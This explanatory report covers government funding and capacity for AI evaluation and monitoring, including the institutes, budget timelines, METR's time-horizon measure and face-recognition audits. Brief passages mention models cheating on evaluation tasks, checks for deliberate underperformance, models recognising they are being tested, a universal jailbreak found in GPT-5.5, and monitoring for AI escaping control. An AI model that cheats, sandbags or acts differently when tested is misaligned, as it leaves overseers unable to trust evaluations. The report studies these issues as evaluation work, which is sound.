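# Public funding for AI monitoring and assessment research: what capacity governments need and how it has been built

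## What it means to monitor and assess AI, and who does it

Public monitoring and assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is work that governments do or fund to find out what AI systems can do, where people use them and what harm results. It ranges from laboratory-style tests of a single model to national statistics on AI adoption. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. The British government set up what it called the first state-backed body for this purpose in November 2023, and by July 2026 an international network of such bodies had ten members.

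Governments already measure many things they do not run. Statistical offices, for example, combine thousands of shop prices into one inflation figure, which central banks use when setting interest rates. AI has no comparably established system of measurement. The tools are new, and companies hold most of the information. People disagree about whether public money should close that gap, and through what kind of institution. They can easily misunderstand one another because terms such as "testing", "oversight" and "AI funding" each have several meanings.

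### Evaluation, monitoring and assessment research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model can find software flaws, for example, testers collect programs with known weaknesses, give the model the code and some of the tools a human attacker would have, and set it a goal, such as breaking into a machine. The model makes many attempts, and a script or a human expert checks whether each one succeeded. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

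Small choices in how a test is set up can change the score considerably. The network of institutes completed its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. Under that guidance, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should define the objective before choosing a test, keep the model's settings and the scoring rules comparable, log what happens, and work repeatedly on elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. It matters because when a model finds no flaws, it may lack the skill or the testers may have asked badly, and the score is the same either way.

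So testers learn more from a success than from a failure. The UK government accepted this at the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) planned tests in four areas (help to malicious users, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of human control) but ruled out using them to declare any system "safe". Red teaming is a related practice in which people hunt for weaknesses in a system and ways to misuse it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it separately from safety evaluation, but the two overlap in practice, and testers of safeguards do a lot of red teaming.

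Monitoring means measuring the same things repeatedly over time to detect changes in AI systems, their use or their effects. For example, a statistics office might ask a sample of organisations in different sectors, such as hospitals, banks and farms, the same question each year about whether they use AI and for what. One year's answers are of modest interest, but a series can show that the share of hospitals using AI has doubled. The series loses most of its value if the office rewords the question partway through. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, use "measurement" to mean gathering any information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" to mean continuing to do so over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) builds on their definition and specifies a common format for the measurements.

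Tests of face recognition systems illustrate the difference between periodic audits and continuous monitoring. In their 2018 Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits. They wanted governments to produce such results continuously, so that it would be clear when a system got worse.

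Proposals differ on how much companies should have to disclose for monitoring. Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments examine only what an ordinary customer could access. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further and suggested requiring disclosures, such as on computing power, and asking leading laboratories to tell the government when they begin large training runs.

Assessment research creates or improves the methods, data and tools that people use to evaluate and monitor AI. Suppose models score better on the software-flaw test every few months. Running the test again would not show whether higher scores mean more break-ins. A study of that question might compare the scores of successive models with later records of attacks, or give the model to some volunteers but not others and see who gets into a practice network. If scores climb but the volunteers with the model do no better,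 the test is measuring something other than danger.

A more basic problem is that a model can score well because its training data happened to include the test questions, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out. The Singaporean institute has worked on how to test a whole system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. In the United States, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a NIST task group of outside organisations that will identify and rank the gaps in evaluation science. Other researchers can readily reuse results of this kind. Gender Shades, for example, drew on a dataset and a method of analysis that NIST had developed earlier.

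To evaluate and monitor AI, a body needs assessment capacity, meaning staff, computing power, secure facilities, model access, legal authority and money. A country can have an institute with little of this capacity. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

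### Assessing, setting standards, regulating and funding research

Assessing a model means producing findings about it. Setting standards means writing down how to build, test or document something so that different companies do it the same way. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a programme to do this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, but a regulator applies binding rules and can punish those who break them. Australia announced an AI regulator in November 2026. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that firms will have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, with "significant penalties" for wrongdoing.

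Funding AI research in general is different from funding assessment, since most of that money goes to making AI better or more useful. The UK has paid for supercomputers for AI research, and the AI Security Institute lists priority access to a computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion among its resources. Counting the whole programme as spending on assessment would overstate that spending many times over.

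Part of the confusion comes from fields where one agency does several of these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of American car safety, where one federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. For frontier AI, the British and American governments have kept testing separate from any power to compel.

AISI is the clearest case of a body that assesses AI without regulating it. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and has no responsibility for release decisions, but it tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The US counterpart, which is part of NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *CAISI Signs Frontier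 AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. A government can evidently do a lot of assessment without the power to regulate, but others then have to be persuaded to act on the findings. For example, a developer may repair a safeguard, or a minister may decide that a new law is needed.

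The drawback is that access requires consent, and not only from the developer. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including a new Google model. Two months earlier, according to ITPro's *Reports*, he had said the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if necessary.

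Assessors don't need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. CAISI needed no agreement with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai to assess their open-weight models in 2026.

A regulator does not have to run tests itself. It can require a company to give an outside evaluator access and then act on the evaluator's report. When a regulator examines a system itself, it usually checks whether the system complies with a particular law, which is a narrower question than an evaluator would ask. A model could pass such an inspection and still have a dangerous ability that no law covers.

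### Who does the testing

When the UK founded its institute in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Several kinds of assessor now work alongside one another, with very different views of the same model:

- Developers can see everything, including training data, unreleased versions and records of use, and they pay for their own tests.
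- Paid outside testers see whatever their contract opens to them, and the developer is normally the customer.
- Non-profit evaluators see public models, plus whatever a developer agrees to show them; donations and grants are their usual income.
- University researchers mostly see what any customer or downloader sees, and live on research grants and their university's own money.
- Government institutes see public models and, where developers agree, unreleased ones; taxpayers pay.

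The last group has some advantages that funding alone would not provide. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, Edwards reports, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon requires some knowledge of how to make weapons, which states guard closely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security.

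Developers know the most about their own systems but have the most obvious conflict of interest. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework". Developers may also disclose little. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the computing power used in training and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety.

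In the voluntary accord that AI companies reached with the White House in autumn 2026, they agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That term could cover both auditors paid by a developer and auditors paid by a government.

### How public money reaches the work

The simplest way to fund an institute is through a departmental budget. A parliament votes money to a ministry, which gives part of it to an institute it houses, as happens with AISI. This is quick to set up, but it makes the institute depend on what happens to its ministry. In July 2026 the British prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office.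 Different officials presumably now argue for its share of the budget.

In the United States, funding a new programme usually takes two laws. An authorisation permits spending up to a set amount and usually says what the money is for. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one year. If Congress authorises $50 million a year for a testing centre, the centre has nothing to spend until an appropriations act passes, and that act may grant $50 million, $10 million or nothing. Headlines about a bill tend to give the authorised figure, which is only the maximum. An agency can also support a new unit from its general appropriation, without any law that mentions the unit by name.

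A research grant pays people outside government, typically at universities or non-profits, for a project with an end date. The AI Security Institute gives grants as well as doing research in-house. A contract gives the government more control because it specifies the work it is buying. Whittlestone and Clark saw a role for outside work of this sort, provided that governments set the objectives and kept the core datasets and tools. Governments can also earmark money for their own institutes. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports a Canadian grant of $2 million to the country's AI Safety Institute in December 2026, for research on cyber defence. A grant of that size can pay for a specific piece of work, but standing capacity requires a permanent team and facilities, funded over several years.

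Finally, a user fee is a charge that a regulated company pays the regulator for reviewing its product or supervising the company. A levy, by contrast, falls on a whole industry, whether or not a given firm has applied for anything. Medicines regulators collect user fees on a large scale, and can do so because a company may not sell a new drug without their approval. An institute that tests only by agreement lacks this power, because a developer that disliked the fee could decline the test.

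### The government institutes

The names of these bodies have changed with the politics around them. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI and was first called the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, notes that the government also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name that June and became CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so it is easily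 confused with the US one.

The founding dates of these institutes can be ambiguous, because governments announce institutes well before the institutes can test anything. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates the US institute to November 2023, while FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* dates it to 2024. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to start it in early 2026, according to Lundie's (2025) *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*. Germany and Malaysia both decided in 2026 to set up institutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* and in *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. Unlike the other institutes, the European AI Office is also a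 regulator, enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

| Institute | Founded | Host at founding, and later moves | Changes of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office from July 2026 | AI Safety Institute until February 2025 |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 (announced) | Department of Commerce, within NIST | US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026 |
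| European AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Ministry of Digital Development and Information (then Communications and Information), at Nanyang Technological University | Digital Trust Centre before its designation |
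| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research institute | None |
| French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Early 2025 | Prime minister's services, with the economy ministry | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |

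## How far public assessment lags behind AI development

Governments announced the nine institutes in the table above between November 2023 and November 2025. The models these institutes test have improved quickly since then, while public bodies are slow to get money, staff and access. There are rough estimates for much of this gap.

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. By comparison, a US agency can wait 18 months or more for money it has asked for.

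### How METR measures the pace

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, with software tools, and a program marks the results. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

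GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work alone for two hours.

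In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Most of the tasks in the measure involve software, come with clear instructions and have answers a computer can check. Few jobs are like that, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. The people it timed were also new to each project, so they probably took longer than someone who knew the code. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not be general.

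Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long.

For a comparison with budgets, though, the speed of growth matters more than the level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which means that the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. This fits METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but also a slower one. METR (2026) had earlier put the long-run doubling time, going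 back to GPT-2, at 196 days, or about seven months, so it is worth working the example with both figures.

### How long public money takes

NIST, which houses the main US testing body, CAISI, works on several budgets at once. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the request for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, was in preparation in March 2026, and the 2027 request was with the White House budget office. The 2026 budget was already law, but almost six months into that fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing the plan for spending it.

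A NIST budget request goes to the Department of Commerce, then to the White House budget office, then to Congress, where the House and Senate each write a version and reconcile the two. After the president signs the bill, officials draft a spending plan, the department and the budget office review it, and Congress approves it before NIST receives the funds (Szakal 2025, *NIST Budget Update*).

Fiscal year 2028 starts 18 months after late March 2026. If the 2028 spending plan takes as long as the 2026 one did, the wait will be at least 24 months. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, for example, an 18-month wait allows five doublings, which multiply the starting figure by 32.

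| Wait for money | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 doublings, a factor of 32 | 2.6 doublings, a factor of about 6 |
| 24 months | 6.7 doublings, a factor of about 100 | 3.4 doublings, a factor of about 11 |

Recent history fits this range. The rise from one hour to 27 hours took 20 months, a doubling every 4.2 months. However, METR changed its tasks in between, so the two measurements are only roughly comparable.

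This does not mean that testers need 32 times as much money. A time horizon describes how hard a task a model can do, and most of the work of testing does not grow in proportion to it. METR needs about a thousand runs to evaluate a model, whether its horizon is one hour or ten. The plan behind a funding request does go out of date, though. If an agency asks for money to build tests that suit a one-hour model, those tests will be far too easy by the time the money comes.

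Some costs do rise with the horizon. Suppose a tester wants 50 new tasks and pays two experts to attempt each one, to get a human time for comparison. That takes 100 hours of expert work if each task takes an hour, and 3,200 hours if each takes 32.

An agency can shorten the wait by moving money it already has. This can happen within a year, but it takes funding from other programmes. In 2026, NIST's laboratory research budget fell by about 1.5%, to $843.9 million, and the agency protected work on critical and emerging technology by spreading the cut over other fields.

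### What each researcher can spend on AI

AI developers now give their staff very large amounts of AI to work with. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and one in ten used $23,000 or more. The median had roughly quadrupled in about two months, from above $600 in mid-August by OpenAI's earlier count. An agency that had based its budget on the August figure would have had far too little money by October.

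No government institute seems to publish a comparable figure for its testers. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per person, or $60 million a year for a team of 100 testers. That is about 7% of what Congress gave NIST for all its laboratory research in 2026. The $2 million that Canada granted its AI Safety Institute in December 2026 would pay for a little over three people for a year.

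These sums probably overstate the gap. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices because it runs its own models, and testers may need less because they don't have to build the next model. Some testers also get AI free. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR, which had about 30 staff in April 2026, receives computing credits from the major AI companies. But access to good tools matters to people who do this kind of work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

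### Hiring and pay

There is little public evidence on how long governments take to hire testers or how far testers' pay falls short, and most of it concerns headcount. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST has shed more than 700 jobs since 2025, including 89 at a laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption. That total doesn't show how many of the people who left worked on AI, but it does show that NIST, which hosts CAISI, was shrinking while AI models were improving.

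Companies can reassign staff faster than public bodies can. The time OpenAI staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved over. If a public body takes six months to fill a post, AI models' time horizons will roughly triple in the meantime at the current rate estimated by METR. Companies also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as public bodies, and they can raise an offer without waiting for a new pay scale.

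### Access to unreleased models

Even a well-staffed tester can assess only what a developer lets it see. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

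Models that a company keeps for its own use are even harder to assess. The time horizons above cover only public models. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes three internal models that Anthropic had in autumn 2026, all better than any the public had seen. The factors in the table therefore start from a model that is already behind the best internal ones.

The fullest outside look at such models came from METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought it could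 help competitors, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, but it had no right to the access itself. Companies grant such access at their discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), although Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers.

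### How quickly tests wear out

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it. This is a problem for methods such as METR's, which estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and so needs some tasks that the model fails. If the model fails hardly any, the data no longer determine that length, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot.

METR released a larger set of tasks at the end of January 2026. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April the margin of error for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. In May METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November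 it introduced longer and more open-ended tasks.

The analysis also became more sensitive to errors in the statistical model. When METR (2026) corrected one in March, its time-horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

Governments often want evidence that a model's capabilities are below some dangerous level. A saturated test can't provide this, though it can still show that the model is capable of at least the hardest tasks in the test.

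The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, has had the same problem as METR's tests. It first came out in January 2025, and by October its leaders had decided that a yearly report was too slow, so they began publishing shorter updates between the annual editions. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25% (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

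### Where testers keep up

When a developer cooperates, a government can learn about a model's dangerous abilities before the public can use them. AISI had access to GPT-5.5 before its release and found that the model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. CAISI has also tested unreleased models.

Running the tests is also fairly quick. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, including repairing broken tasks and checking for cheating. That is short compared with the 3.6 months in which horizons double, and even more so compared with a budget cycle. A team that already has money, tests and access can therefore keep up with new releases reasonably well, although METR skips some models because it lacks staff.

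AI progress also helps testers, because language models can read large amounts of text far faster than people can. METR uses them to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and people then review those runs. In METR's work on GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

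This help has not yet extended to inventing tests, so people still have to design a replacement when a test is no longer informative. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

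## The arguments for and against public funding

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made the best-known early case for public funding in August 2021, more than two years before any government had an AI institute. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark worked at Anthropic, a company that their scheme would measure. They objected that governments learned about AI mostly by calling in experts whenever a problem came up, and they wanted permanent teams that measure AI continuously.

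### The 2021 proposal

The teams would measure products already in use for bias and for how well they work in unfamiliar conditions. Where no test existed, the government would pay for one, such as a set of recordings in regional accents to check speech recognition. The teams would also track which research fields publish most, how benchmark scores change, and how much data and computing power new systems use. Some of the value would come from comparing measurements. For example, image recognition has a standard test, ImageNet, and harder variants that use confusing or stylised pictures. If scores rise on the standard test but not on the variants, the technology is becoming more capable but not more reliable.

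Whittlestone and Clark wanted the core of AI monitoring and assessment done inside government, so that the staff doing it would work close to policymakers and measure what policymakers needed to know. Government would also gain reusable tools and technical staff who could advise other departments. Outside researchers would do the parts that need deeper expertise, such as judging whether new papers contain a breakthrough.

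The failure they feared most was a measurement body that no policymaker listens to. To avoid it, they suggested starting with small pilots, each tied to a need that some department already had:

- find out whom AI datasets leave out, and pay to fill the gaps
- use publication data to see where national research is strong
- hold competitions that show how fast a field is moving
- fund better test methods in commercially important areas
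- track the use of AI for economically important tasks
- keep a national record of harm caused by AI
- monitor adoption sector by sector
- monitor who controls the talent, data and computing power

The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT all run databases of AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, according to the CAISI report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). A participant in CAISI's workshops complained that these databases depend on what the news covers.

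### What happened to the predictions

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did nothing. Governments then did part of what the two had asked for by setting up institutes for frontier models, so events since 2021 are only a loose test of those predictions.

They expected companies to exploit the lack of measurement and deploy AI that harms other people, while governments lacked the tools to respond. Governments did lack those tools, but in some of the best-documented cases, including the police and child-welfare systems described below, a government body was using the harmful system.

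They also expected the gap in knowledge between companies and governments to widen, and nasty surprises to lead to hurried, imprecise laws. The gap has widened in at least one respect, because companies now keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. Hurried laws are harder to find. The EU's AI Act was already in draft when they wrote and did not become law until 2024. British police have used face recognition on stored photographs since 2013, but there was still no comprehensive law on it in 2026, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

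Finally, they predicted that companies would fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests. A large private industry has appeared. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2024 British government count of 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services), with more than 12,500 staff. The count doesn't show that commercial interests skew these firms' results, and the prediction left out non-profit evaluators such as METR.

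### Tests as a public good

A good AI test is expensive to develop, but once its method and results are public, a rival developer, a hospital or a regulator can use them for free without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call this a public good, and they expect firms to produce too little of it because the firm that pays gets only part of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives further reasons to expect too little testing. Many AI harms fall on third parties, which weakens a developer's incentive to prevent them, and a developer that delays a release for more tests can lose customers to a less careful competitor.

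Face recognition is a good example of what public testing can add. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) checked two standard sets of face photographs, one of them released by NIST, and found that about 80% and 86% of the people in them were lighter-skinned. They then built a balanced set and used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The audit built on NIST's work partly by exposing a flaw in its dataset, which it could do because the dataset was public.

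Many people cited the result as if it were about face recognition, but guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising them. NIST measured recognition itself. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. A private tester could hardly have assembled this collection of mugshots, visa and immigration pictures, and images from border crossings.

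The biggest differences were in false positives, where the software wrongly matches two different people. These rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. The rate of false negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three. For some of the most accurate search algorithms, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives. A police force or border agency could therefore avoid much of the problem by buying a better product, but only if someone had already tested the products against each other.

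NIST has since turned the study into something close to the continuous monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. A table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's error rates for its best and worst demographic group, and NIST was still updating it in March 2025. But participation is voluntary. Amazon, which marketed face-scanning software to US police, was missing from the 2019 study because its cloud-based product did not fit NIST's procedures, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

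None of this proves that taxpayers should pay. If developers create the risk, it seems fair for them to pay to measure it, and a user fee or levy could raise the money. But that doesn't justify letting developers do the testing. Although companies already publish plenty of benchmarks, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that most measured things like accuracy, and that there were no consistent tests for bias or wider social effects. Because companies have the least reason to build those tests, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public institutes that build and maintain tests, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they examine.

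### What developers know, and what they don't

A common argument for public funding is that developers understand their systems and governments do not. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a government that gets its information from companies will see mostly what suits those companies.

Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, accepts that regulators know less than companies but points out that companies are still finding out what their own systems can do. She draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. She notes that the EU's AI Act uses the word "risk" 767 times and mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense. The Act requires companies to document plans for dangers that nobody may have foreseen.

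This objection is strong against oversight by paperwork but much weaker against public testing, and it may even support testing. If a developer doesn't know what its model can do, it can't disclose it, so somebody has to test the model. The objection still partly applies to testing, because testers can only look for abilities and failures they have thought of. Howell also argues that monitors need to understand the industries that use AI as well as the technology, and even people with only the technical skills are already scarce.

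### Whether the testers should work for the state

Even people who don't trust developers to test their own systems may prefer private testers to civil servants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors can pay more, offer more specialised skills and grow faster than a government agency. It also cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to direct government testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, and that they come from a wider range of backgrounds than a developer's staff. They often lack permission to do so. A legal "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in the public interest, which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for in March 2024, would cost a government very little.

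Charities can move quickly too. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international body to watch for AI systems escaping human control, and think philanthropic money could start it now. But a monitoring series is of little use if it stops, and Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that projects tied to one think tank or company may not last as long as a function the state has to perform. The job cuts at NIST have since weakened that argument.

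These points are good reasons for governments to buy some testing from outside, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed anyway, but they don't settle who should pay. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy that a publicly funded auditor doesn't.

Public funding creates a different conflict of interest, because governments also want good news about AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites a British government review which estimated that fully digitising public services, with AI a large part of that, could save more than £45 billion a year. A ministry that has promised such savings will not welcome a finding that the software is unfit. In 2020 the auditing organisation Eticas delivered an audit of a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Eticas did the work for the responsible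 ministry, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system. Neither the ministry nor the institution has published the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who write for Eticas, described its findings six years later without naming the country.

### Measurement, rules and the market

Without measurements, people who write rules have to guess where the harm is. But a misleading measurement can be worse than none, and critics of public testing worry that an official result will reassure people when it shouldn't. The child-welfare system is an example of how this can happen even when the numbers are reported correctly.

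The system predicts which children the authorities will separate from their families, which happens to about 3 in 1,000. Its headline score was 0.94, meaning that if you pick one child who was separated and one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher risk 94% of the time. This is different from 94% accuracy. The system raises an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and those alerts identified 73% of the separations. Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. The system would flag 5,000 children, including about 220 of the 300, and miss the other 80. More than 95% of the alerts would be for children who were never separated.

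The model was also designed to predict the wrong outcome. The developers tried five possible outcomes and chose removal from home because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious harm without being removed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that caseworkers were being sent to children who resembled past cases, while children the agency had never noticed were still being missed.

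Pre-release tests of frontier models can also give false assurance, because they take place in controlled settings and some models can tell that they are being tested, as Rao and colleagues note. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing what a test missed next to what it found, but some risk will remain because ministers and journalists will still quote the headline figure.

Some people would rather let the market sort good products from bad and regulate later, if at all. Public measurement is compatible with that view because it doesn't require early rules. A market can only reward safer products if customers can tell which ones they are. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to publish rankings for this reason, along the lines of Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. Published results can also change products without legislation. After the Gender Shades audit,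 IBM updated its system to reduce the bias, though no law required it to. Rankings work less well when the buyer isn't the person at risk, as when a ministry scores a child, who isn't the customer and can't switch to another supplier.

### Measuring before the crisis, and acting on the result

Nobody can go back and measure what a system was doing five years ago. British police, for example, use a face search in the Police National Database that compares a picture of a suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. The search went live in 2013, but the government did not commission independent tests until winter 2023, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's public measurement institute, carried out the tests.

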